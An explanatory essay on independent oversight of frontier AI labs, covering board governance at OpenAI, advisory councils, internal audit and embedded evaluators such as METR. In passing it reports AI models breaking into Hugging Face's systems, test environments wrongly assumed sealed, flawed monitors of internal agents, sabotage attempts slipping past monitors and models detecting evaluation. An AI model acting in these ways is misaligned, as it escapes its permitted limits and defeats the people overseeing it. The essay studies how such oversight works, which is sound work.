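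OpenAI has cited WilmerHale's review in its defence, but the review is compatible with much of Toner's account. Directors can stop believing what they hear about safety without thinking any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement, including its complaint about candour, accurately described its reasons. The summary includes no finding on whether Altman misled the board. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI hadn't released the full report to employees, the press or the public.

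Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims and called Altman "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They also wrote that ChatGPT had begun as a research project based on a model that had been available for more than eight months, which makes it easier to understand why nobody told the board. Toner and McCauley stood by their decision.

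### What the 2026 trial added

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, the former technology chief, all testified that Altman had misled people. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman disagreed when Musk's lawyer put their claims to him, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

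Four directors' accounts are better evidence than one, but they aren't independent, because the directors had heard some of the same stories from the same executives. Each had also taken part in the crisis and had reasons to defend their own conduct.

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had argued that OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

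The trial also drew attention to the old board's inability to make its firing of Altman last, even though it kept its formal powers throughout. Altman and his critics largely agree on this. In a podcast interview quoted by California Insider, he had said that the board could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. He clarified in court that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

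Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors had less experience with safety than their predecessors. OpenAI made other changes after the review, including an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline could reveal concerns like Sutskever's sooner, if someone independent of the chief executive reads the messages.

### When an overseer might later want a job

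Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026. At the time, Anthropic (2026) said he would return to Stanford University that July to lead two programmes. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, according to Reuters' *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026).

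There is no public evidence that Cuéllar wanted the job while he was a trustee or that it affected anything he did. His earlier plans suggest he expected to be somewhere else. He also gave up his seat to take the job, so he doesn't oversee his own employer.

The move is still relevant to independence. The rule that Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company covers only what they own now. A trustee who might later want a well-paid job there has a reason not to annoy its executives, and the executives are more likely to offer a job to a trustee they enjoyed working with. This could affect the remaining trustees even if none of them ever discusses a job, because they have seen a colleague get one.

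The prospect of a future job may lead people to soften their judgements to please an employer, or to work harder to impress one. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated inflated those companies' ratings before moving. But Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their peers.

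Trustees could agree to wait a year or two before joining the company. American law similarly bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. A waiting period would put off some good candidates, particularly in a field with so few experts, and the company would lose potential hires who already understand it. A milder rule would require trustees to disclose immediately any talks about a job and take no part in decisions until the talks end.

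### An audit team that reports to the board

The main remedy for the board's lack of information is an internal audit team, whose members are employees but report to the directors and are independent of management. Most publicly listed companies use a system in which the staff who build a product are responsible for its risks, a risk team helps and questions them, and the internal auditors check whether this works. A chief risk officer might report to the board that the danger from a model is low, while the head of internal audit would report how far the directors should trust that judgement.

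Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI lab could ask why staff ran some tests and skipped others, sit in on discussions of ambiguous results, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Employees who fear retaliation could bring concerns to these auditors without taking confidential material outside the company. An auditor might well have noticed the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey before METR did.

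Auditors would also address the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model, because the board would depend less on what the chief executive chose to share. The former OpenAI directors complained that they couldn't tell how well the safety processes worked, and auditors could have checked this. But Schuett says it is difficult to tell what, if anything, auditors would have changed in 2023. They couldn't have stopped 700 employees from threatening to leave, though they might have given the board better evidence.

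Auditors would delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and related work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company. Executives who believe a delay helps a less careful competitor would probably disagree.

Managers can informally influence a team that is officially independent. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, and there are no established methods for auditing a frontier lab. A method that works this year may not suit next year's models. Directors can also receive so many reports from different reviewers that they stop reading them closely.

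Studies of other industries link internal audit with stronger financial controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Studies of independent directors have much the same problem.

Internal auditors are also insiders. The company hires them, probably from the same small field as its other staff, and they may come to share its mission and assumptions. They can help most when managers know something that the board doesn't. An internal auditor at OpenAI could have told the directors about ChatGPT before its launch. But an internal auditor at Anthropic might have assumed, like everyone else there, that Irregular's test environments were sealed.

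## What happens to outside advisers who cannot decide anything?

A member of an advisory council is an outsider whom the company can ignore, unlike an internal auditor, who works for the company but can go straight to its directors. The company usually chooses the council's members, picks the questions they consider and decides how much to tell them. A few councils have disagreed with their companies openly enough for the public to see what followed.

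### Google's council never met

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss problems such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. According to Schuett and colleagues, Google planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions.

Two of the appointments immediately upset Google employees. More than 2,000 signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which bothered employees who had protested against Google's work for the US military. A third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter. Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

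The council never gave any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened. Its short life suggests that when a company recruits people who don't share its assumptions, its staff may find them unacceptable. James's politics differed sharply from those of many Google employees, but she wasn't known for work on AI, so it's hard to say which mistakes she would have caught. Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving the first appointments to a special committee with enough time and expertise, as Meta did for its Oversight Board.

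### Axon's board won one argument and lost another

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its AI ethics board began work in 2018. In its first report the following year, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because members thought the technology was too inaccurate, especially for some ethnic groups. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

The board also spent about a year discussing drones armed with Tasers. Axon first proposed a small pilot in which police would use the drone only when an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. In the spring of 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for schools. Schuett and colleagues write that Axon hadn't consulted the board first.

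Nine members resigned within days, including Miles Brundage, who later led the team that wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Schuett and colleagues give the board's size as eleven, though the vote implies twelve. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project at about the same time. Civil liberties groups and much of the press had also attacked the plan, so the resignations may not have been decisive.

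Axon replaced the board later that year with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. Axon also eventually stopped following the earlier advice on face recognition. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers could publish

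In 2016, DeepMind's health division appointed nine independent reviewers. The division was developing Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient showed signs of kidney injury. The reviewers could question employees, hire their own experts and publish an annual report.

The reviewers' 2017 report examined a deal in which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Britain's data protection regulator had just ruled that the trust had broken the law. The reviewers criticised the agreement behind the deal as unclear, but journalists had revealed the agreement the year before.

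The second report, in June 2018, was more far-sighted. The reviewers asked what would protect DeepMind Health if its parent company, Alphabet, later told it to do something it had promised not to do. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, a reorganisation that ended the reviewers' role. DeepMind said hospitals would keep control of their patients' data, but that a panel designed for a British company was unlikely to suit a global one.

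### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI announced a council of psychologists, psychiatrists and other specialists to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* counted eight members at the launch, while OpenAI's page lists six. That difference alone doesn't show that anyone resigned in protest.

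OpenAI's example of useful advice comes from before the council formally existed. The company had asked some of the future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It says their answers shaped the tone of the messages. If that account is right, the advisers had real influence on a sensitive matter, but they were asked how to build the controls, not whether to release a product.

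Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026 and that the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that users could become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get round the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

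The age checks were a serious weakness. At times the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would have let through roughly 12 million of them.

OpenAI delayed the feature in early March but said it was still coming. Later that month, it confirmed it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The company wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment first. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

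The council got the outcome it wanted, but so did several other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, lists the other pressures. Engineers had trouble getting models to write explicit material without also describing illegal acts. Some employees thought the feature had little to do with OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

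OpenAI's own staff had warned about compulsive use and about users withdrawing from real relationships, so the council probably didn't uncover a blind spot. The advisers may have helped mainly by giving those employees respected allies, much as one dissenting actor helped the participants in Solomon Asch's experiments.

### OpenAI's other advisers

In April 2025, while OpenAI was trying to loosen its nonprofit's control over the business, it appointed a temporary commission to advise the nonprofit. Its members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a health foundation. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the commission could help "shore up credibility" with California's attorney general, whose approval OpenAI needed.

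According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*, the commission concluded that the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern. It didn't simply endorse the original plan. But OpenAI had announced in May, about two months before the commission reported, that the nonprofit would keep control, so the advice supported a decision the company had already made public.

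Ross later joined the well-being council. Daniel Zingale, who convened the commission, had also been an executive at the California Endowment, according to OpenAI's *Nonprofit commission advisors*. Companies may find it easier to reappoint an adviser they know, or to recruit that adviser's colleagues, than to find someone new.

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, describes a newer group with a narrower job, which is to guide how the company reviews and communicates mathematical results from its models. OpenAI formed the group after an internal model solved more than 100 long-standing problems faster than the company's own mathematicians expected. Its stated role doesn't include deciding whether to train such a model.

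The Mission Advisory Council is the hardest to assess, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its members, remit or advice. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in autumn 2026, addressed their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, saying that all three had oversight responsibility for safety. But the committee can halt a release and the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so the letter doesn't show what power the council has.

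The three researchers denied overstepping their jobs in their dealings with outsiders. They worried that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with independent experts. If they are right, outside advisers at OpenAI would learn less, however much official access they had.

| Council | Task | Advice | What the company did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
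| **Google, 2019** | Discuss hard cases in AI ethics | None | Nothing to act on | Google closed it after nine days |
| **Axon, 2018–2022** | Advise on police technology | No face recognition on body cameras; no Taser drone pilot | Followed the first for years; announced a broader drone plan, then paused it | Nine members resigned |
| **DeepMind Health, 2016–2018** | Examine the division and report publicly | Clearer data agreements; protection from Alphabet's future orders | Moved the Streams team to Google | It closed with the reorganisation |
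| **OpenAI's nonprofit commission, 2025** | Advise the nonprofit | Keep and strengthen nonprofit control | Had already said the nonprofit would keep control | It delivered its report |
| **OpenAI's well-being council, since 2025** | Advise on healthy use of AI | No adult mode | Planned to proceed, then shelved it for several reasons | Still listed by OpenAI |

### Publishing, resigning and being asked early

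Advisers need more than the right to publish to have influence. DeepMind Health's reviewers had the most freedom to publish, but they did not have the most influence. Their reports made useful criticism public, and they could raise the question of Alphabet's control without anyone's permission. But publication works by embarrassing a company, and Alphabet was apparently willing to accept some embarrassment to carry out its reorganisation. OpenAI's well-being council had no comparable series of public reports, and its objection to adult mode became widely known through journalists. OpenAI had delayed the feature before the press reported that objection, so publicity can't fully explain the retreat.

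Resignation can force a company to respond quickly, but advisers can use it only once. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the possibility of leaving makes a complaint more powerful, but that people who leave give up the chance to complain again. The board members who resigned from Axon may have caused its pause, but they had no say over what the company did afterwards.

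The threat to resign is also more believable from an adviser with little to lose. Axon paid its advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or about $15,000 for the usual two meetings. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries, which makes resigning a much larger sacrifice. A famous adviser can do more damage by leaving, but a company that has already received good publicity for appointing its advisers may not care much who leaves two years later.

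The explanation that best fits the successes is that the companies consulted their advisers before deciding. Axon asked about face recognition before it had a product to defend, and OpenAI asked about parental controls while it was still designing them. By contrast, OpenAI briefed its council on adult mode three months after Altman had publicly promised the feature. The experiments on accountability also support asking before people commit themselves.

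Yet Axon consulted its board early about the drone, lost the vote, and later announced something more ambitious. Perhaps companies ask early when they don't mind changing course. An adviser would then seem influential on parental controls and powerless on a promising product, even if the timing made no difference. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

A British dispute over drug policy is a harder test, because the advisers had all three sources of influence. The law required ministers to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before reclassifying a drug. In 2008, the council publicly advised against moving cannabis to a stricter category, but the government moved it anyway. When the council's chair, David Nutt, kept criticising the policy, the home secretary dismissed him, and several members resigned. The resignations helped lead the government to agree to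 principles protecting its scientific advisers' freedom to speak, but cannabis stayed in the stricter category.

### Do companies tell powerless advisers more?

Defenders of purely advisory bodies argue that executives will speak more openly to people who can't overrule them. There is little direct evidence for this from AI companies, but Adams and Ferreira's model of boards supports it under some conditions.

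If the board has no independence (I = 0), the chief executive always makes the final choice. He can't lose control by sharing what he knows, so he always shares it. The average loss from choosing the wrong project is then s + g², where s is the uncertainty left after advice and g is his bias.

If g is 0.05, as before, the average loss is about 0.018, which is practically the same as with the moderately independent board and far below the 0.086 with the fully independent one. But if g is 0.3, he and his advisers want such different things that he can't trust anything they tell him, so s returns to 1/12 and the average loss rises to about 0.17.

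Advisers without decision-making power can therefore work well against a blind spot, but they work badly when executives have already accepted the danger. OpenAI was in roughly that position on adult mode in January.

Executives who speak freely because an adviser has no vote may stop if the adviser can publish what they say. DeepMind Health's reviewers had access and also published a report, which is some evidence that openness and publication can coexist. A company could also let advisers publish their conclusions while keeping patient records or security details confidential.

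Critics think advisory councils mainly lend respectability. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for ethics principles that serve mostly as public relations, and note that a company can appoint celebrities to a board for the "glamor". The worry applies even when the advisers are sincere. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, wrote in 1968 that officials encouraged George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the Vietnam War, to argue against each escalation. Ball felt he had done his duty and his colleagues felt they had heard the other side, but the war continued.

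Outsiders could judge this criticism more easily if companies published the question they asked their advisers, the advice they received and their response. OpenAI named its well-being advisers before the dispute over adult mode, so it received public credit for consulting experts, but the public learned from journalists that those experts had unanimously disagreed.

### Designing an ethics board

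In their paper on ethics boards, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier treat a board as an extra layer of defence. They set out five main design choices but don't recommend a single design.

| Choice | Main options | What the company has to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| **Responsibilities** | Advise directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers | Some of these jobs need much more time and specialist knowledge than others |
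| **Legal structure** | A separate body under contract, or a group inside the company | A separate body is more independent; an internal one gets information more easily, but managers can disband it |
| **Membership** | Who appoints and removes members, how many there are, what they know, and their hours and pay | Part-time experts are easier to recruit but understand the company less well |
| **Decisions** | Voting rules, meetings, and whether the company must comply | A high voting threshold can prevent the board from acting |
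| **Resources** | Money, information and outside experts | Direct funding gives the company leverage over the board |

Making decisions binding is the most obvious way to strengthen an ethics board, and the one companies have the most reason to refuse. Even with a contract, a company could release a model against the board's decision and pay the penalty, which might be small next to the model's revenue. A compromise would let the company's directors overrule the ethics board only with a majority as large as the one that supported its decision. Meta's was the only ethics board with binding powers when Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023.

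Several weaker protections would also have helped in the cases above. Schuett and colleagues think that a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, and that a company shouldn't be able to remove a board member over a substantive decision. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which costs about $20 million a year, through a trust that it funds several years in advance. An AI lab that did the same couldn't punish an unwelcome opinion by cutting next year's budget.

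A board also needs ways to learn what the company doesn't volunteer. Schuett and colleagues suggest asking for documents, building relationships with a few trusted employees and comparing several sources, since managers may be too positive and whistleblowers too negative. Insiders can be useful advisers too. An internal committee at DeepMind played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

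A board that can meet only at fixed times, or when the company invites it, may not be able to respond to an emergency. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and Axon announced its drone only nine days after the Uvalde shooting.

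## How independent are evaluators who work inside a lab?

An evaluator who works inside a lab can watch staff train a model, ask why they skipped a test, and check the answer against the company's records, while an advisory council may wait months for its next meeting. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators roughly this level of access.

Dario Amodei was the first to promise access for outside evaluators, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he proposed that every frontier company give them "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors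 who work inside some banks. Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Six people from METR, and a consulting firm

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei made his promise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw data that included staff numbers and AI use.

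On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

Six evaluators is a small team for a company with more than 5,000 employees. Gyges thinks METR is too small to even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders, so it couldn't send many more without neglecting its other work. But financial auditors check only a sample of invoices, which the company can't predict, and a small team could check an AI lab's work the same way if it were free to choose what to examine.

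Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent engineered pandemics. Its specialty is close to the chemical and biological risks that METR's reviews didn't cover. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

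The largest partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. When they announced the partnership in September, no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

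### OpenAI's first phase

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Goodfire and Transluce develop ways to study what happens inside them. OpenAI calls staff from all four organisations "embedded assessors".

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Altman had offered "employee level" access, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, but thinks OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations.

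OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September. It calls the agreements a first phase. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about the Accord is plausible, but points out that OpenAI made it without mentioning Altman's pledge. The company and its critics can both be right, because the Accord commits companies to less than Altman pledged.

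A limited project can still find serious problems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in actual use, though METR hasn't verified this.

The difference between a defined project and employee-level access matters most for finding blind spots. An employee who wonders whether a test network is sealed can ask the engineer who set it up, while an assessor who may speak only to approved contacts must first persuade the company that the question is worth asking. At Anthropic in June, nobody would have thought to nominate a contact for that question, because everyone believed the network was sealed.

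The contract also has to specify who decides when an assessor and the lab disagree about access. If the lab decides, its refusal is final. The decision could instead go to another body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which already has the right to demand information. A contract can also require a cooling-off period before an assessor takes a job at the lab, like the waiting period that trustees could agree to.

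### Who pays

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations, and the donors it names include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. The European AI Office pays it for technical help. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction.

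The first of Gyges's two objections is that METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for the use of their models. These tokens can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling them, and in the study of research speed, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. But METR would have to raise much more money if the companies stopped supplying them.

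The other objection concerns donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Under its earlier name, Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

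METR's ban covers donations from the companies' employees, but its published wording doesn't mention their investors. Another of METR's funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has mostly distributed the money of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. It isn't obvious which way this would push METR, because Tallinn stands to gain if Anthropic prospers but has also spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity. The funding is more likely to affect which questions seem important, since donors and evaluators who already agree about the main dangers have little reason to look for others.

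Accenture's conflict of interest is easier to see. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture probably isn't financially dependent on Anthropic. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be roughly 0.3% of revenue a year. But the staff at Faculty who do the evaluations could depend on the contract much more. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could disrupt its own projects and alarm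 its clients.

### Access that a company can withdraw

METR's evaluators are at Anthropic because the company lets them in, and Gyges argues that they know it can remove them if they don't "play nice". METR acknowledged a version of this problem in its November report on research speed, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Research on financial analysts suggests that this worry is reasonable. William Mayew found in 2008 that analysts with a more favourable view of a company were more likely to get to ask questions on its calls with investors. An evaluator who loses access to unreleased models has no good substitute, whereas an analyst who can't ask questions can still read the company's audited accounts.

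Expelling METR would now embarrass Anthropic, which has told the public, Congress and its shareholders how seriously it takes outside evaluation. A company can narrow an evaluator's access with much less attention. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

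Anthropic may have had a harmless reason for dropping the check, such as the time needed to sort thousands of jobs into two overlapping categories. But without such a check, an outsider can't verify what a lab says about its priorities, and here the company itself decided to drop it. The public knows this only because METR disclosed it. An agreement could require a company to explain in writing whenever it withdraws something it had promised, and let the evaluator publish the explanation.

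### From a veto to redactions

Control over publication has changed more than anything else in METR's dealings with Anthropic. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included non-public information only if the companies had approved it.

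Anthropic could still have blocked METR's October review of its misalignment assessment altogether, but the terms changed that month. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company couldn't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. Under the new terms, which METR describes in its November publications, Anthropic may remove any non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

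Suppose an evaluator finds that a lab's monitors miss a third of the sabotage attempts in a test. A lab that can veto publication can keep this finding secret. If the lab can only redact the report, it can remove the figure and the description of the test, but the evaluator can still write that the monitoring is weak and that the lab has withheld the evidence. Customers, regulators and the lab's directors would then know what to ask about.

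The new terms were first tested in November, when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the study of research speed. The redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

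Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could help other developers move faster, is believable for most of these items. An estimate of algorithmic progress might well help a competitor choose which kind of research to pursue. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. New reviewers would be most useful in that situation, and the redactions prevent them from seeing the evidence. If METR shares one of Anthropic's assumptions, nobody else can examine the same evidence and notice.

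A second outside team could read the full evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees with METR. The team should have a different background, since one from the same circle would add much less. A company can also sometimes publish such evidence directly. OpenAI recently released data on how well successive models predict text, which Mowshowitz called an "excellent sign".

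### Friends, colleagues and job offers

Gyges's most serious objection is based on METR's own disclosure that it has social ties to lab staff and shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, since an accountant would have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people under audit, or if their bosses had that kind of history with the client's managers.

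There is some evidence that weaker ties than these affect professional judgement. A 2016 study of Chinese listed companies by Yuyan Guan and colleagues found that auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to give a favourable opinion, and that these clients were more likely to have to revise their profits down later. An AI evaluator who has worked in the same building as lab staff for years may know them better than two graduates of a large university know each other.

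METR's main safeguard is its policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. One member of the team that studied research speed had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This is a sensible precaution against personal interest, but it does less to address assumptions the whole team shares, because the colleague presumably knows many of the same people.

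Disclosure can also make biased advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough and made worse estimates. The comparison with METR is loose, since its staff aren't paid to mislead anyone, but a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at a lab still can't know how far to adjust for it.

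METR's November publications are a partial test of the prediction in Gyges's September 16 essay. METR told the public that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, although the company's wording suggested otherwise. It also criticised the redactions and reported the dropped check. Evaluators who only wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic would have done none of this. But these criticisms didn't require Anthropic to give up anything of great value. Ties of friendship and access would matter most if METR had to tell the company that a finished model was too dangerous to release, which it has not yet done.

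This closeness also has advantages. METR's staff know where a lab's evidence is likely to be weak partly because they have spent years talking to the people who produce it. Accountants with no such ties could follow every procedure correctly and never consider whether a model had detected that it was being tested. Complete independence would also be hard to achieve in such a small industry. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025 and so partly owns one of OpenAI's four assessors.

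### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from conversations with staff, but staff may not feel free to talk. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in autumn 2026, the three gave this warning about their former colleagues. They deny that they overstepped their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

A company can have good reasons to discipline an employee over contact with outsiders, since a competitor could use details of a training method and a criminal could exploit details of a security flaw. If the three revealed such things without permission, dismissing them would be little evidence of OpenAI's attitude to criticism, but it would be strong evidence if they discussed safety problems with experts whom OpenAI had itself invited in. Anyone who read the messages could tell which is closer to the truth, and the Safety and Security Committee has the authority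 to ask for them.

The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. Staff who can't tell what they are allowed to say will tend to say less than the rules permit. In an invented example, three employees know about a flaw in a model's safety tests, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has about a 66% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals lower each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 14%. The company could therefore keep its promise of access in full while its evaluators learned far less.

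The law gives such employees limited protection. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention disclosures to private evaluators. A lab could close that gap by promising in writing not to punish employees for answering an embedded evaluator's questions. This would carry little risk for the lab, because the evaluator is already bound to confidentiality.

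### Changing who pays and who can refuse

Anthropic would prefer that a pooled fund or the government pay its evaluators, instead of paying them itself. AI companies would pay into the fund, and someone independent of them would choose the evaluators and set their fees. An evaluator who reported bad news would then have no reason to fear losing the next contract.

The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit on smoke particles, when about 59% did. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random,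 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited began to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the central fund achieved by itself. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, and they are difficult to copy in AI because nobody can yet measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way anyone with the right equipment can remeasure a chimney's smoke. The Gujarat auditors also knew the truth and misreported it. Pooled funding makes it easier for evaluators to be honest about problems they have found, but it doesn't help them detect problems in the first place.

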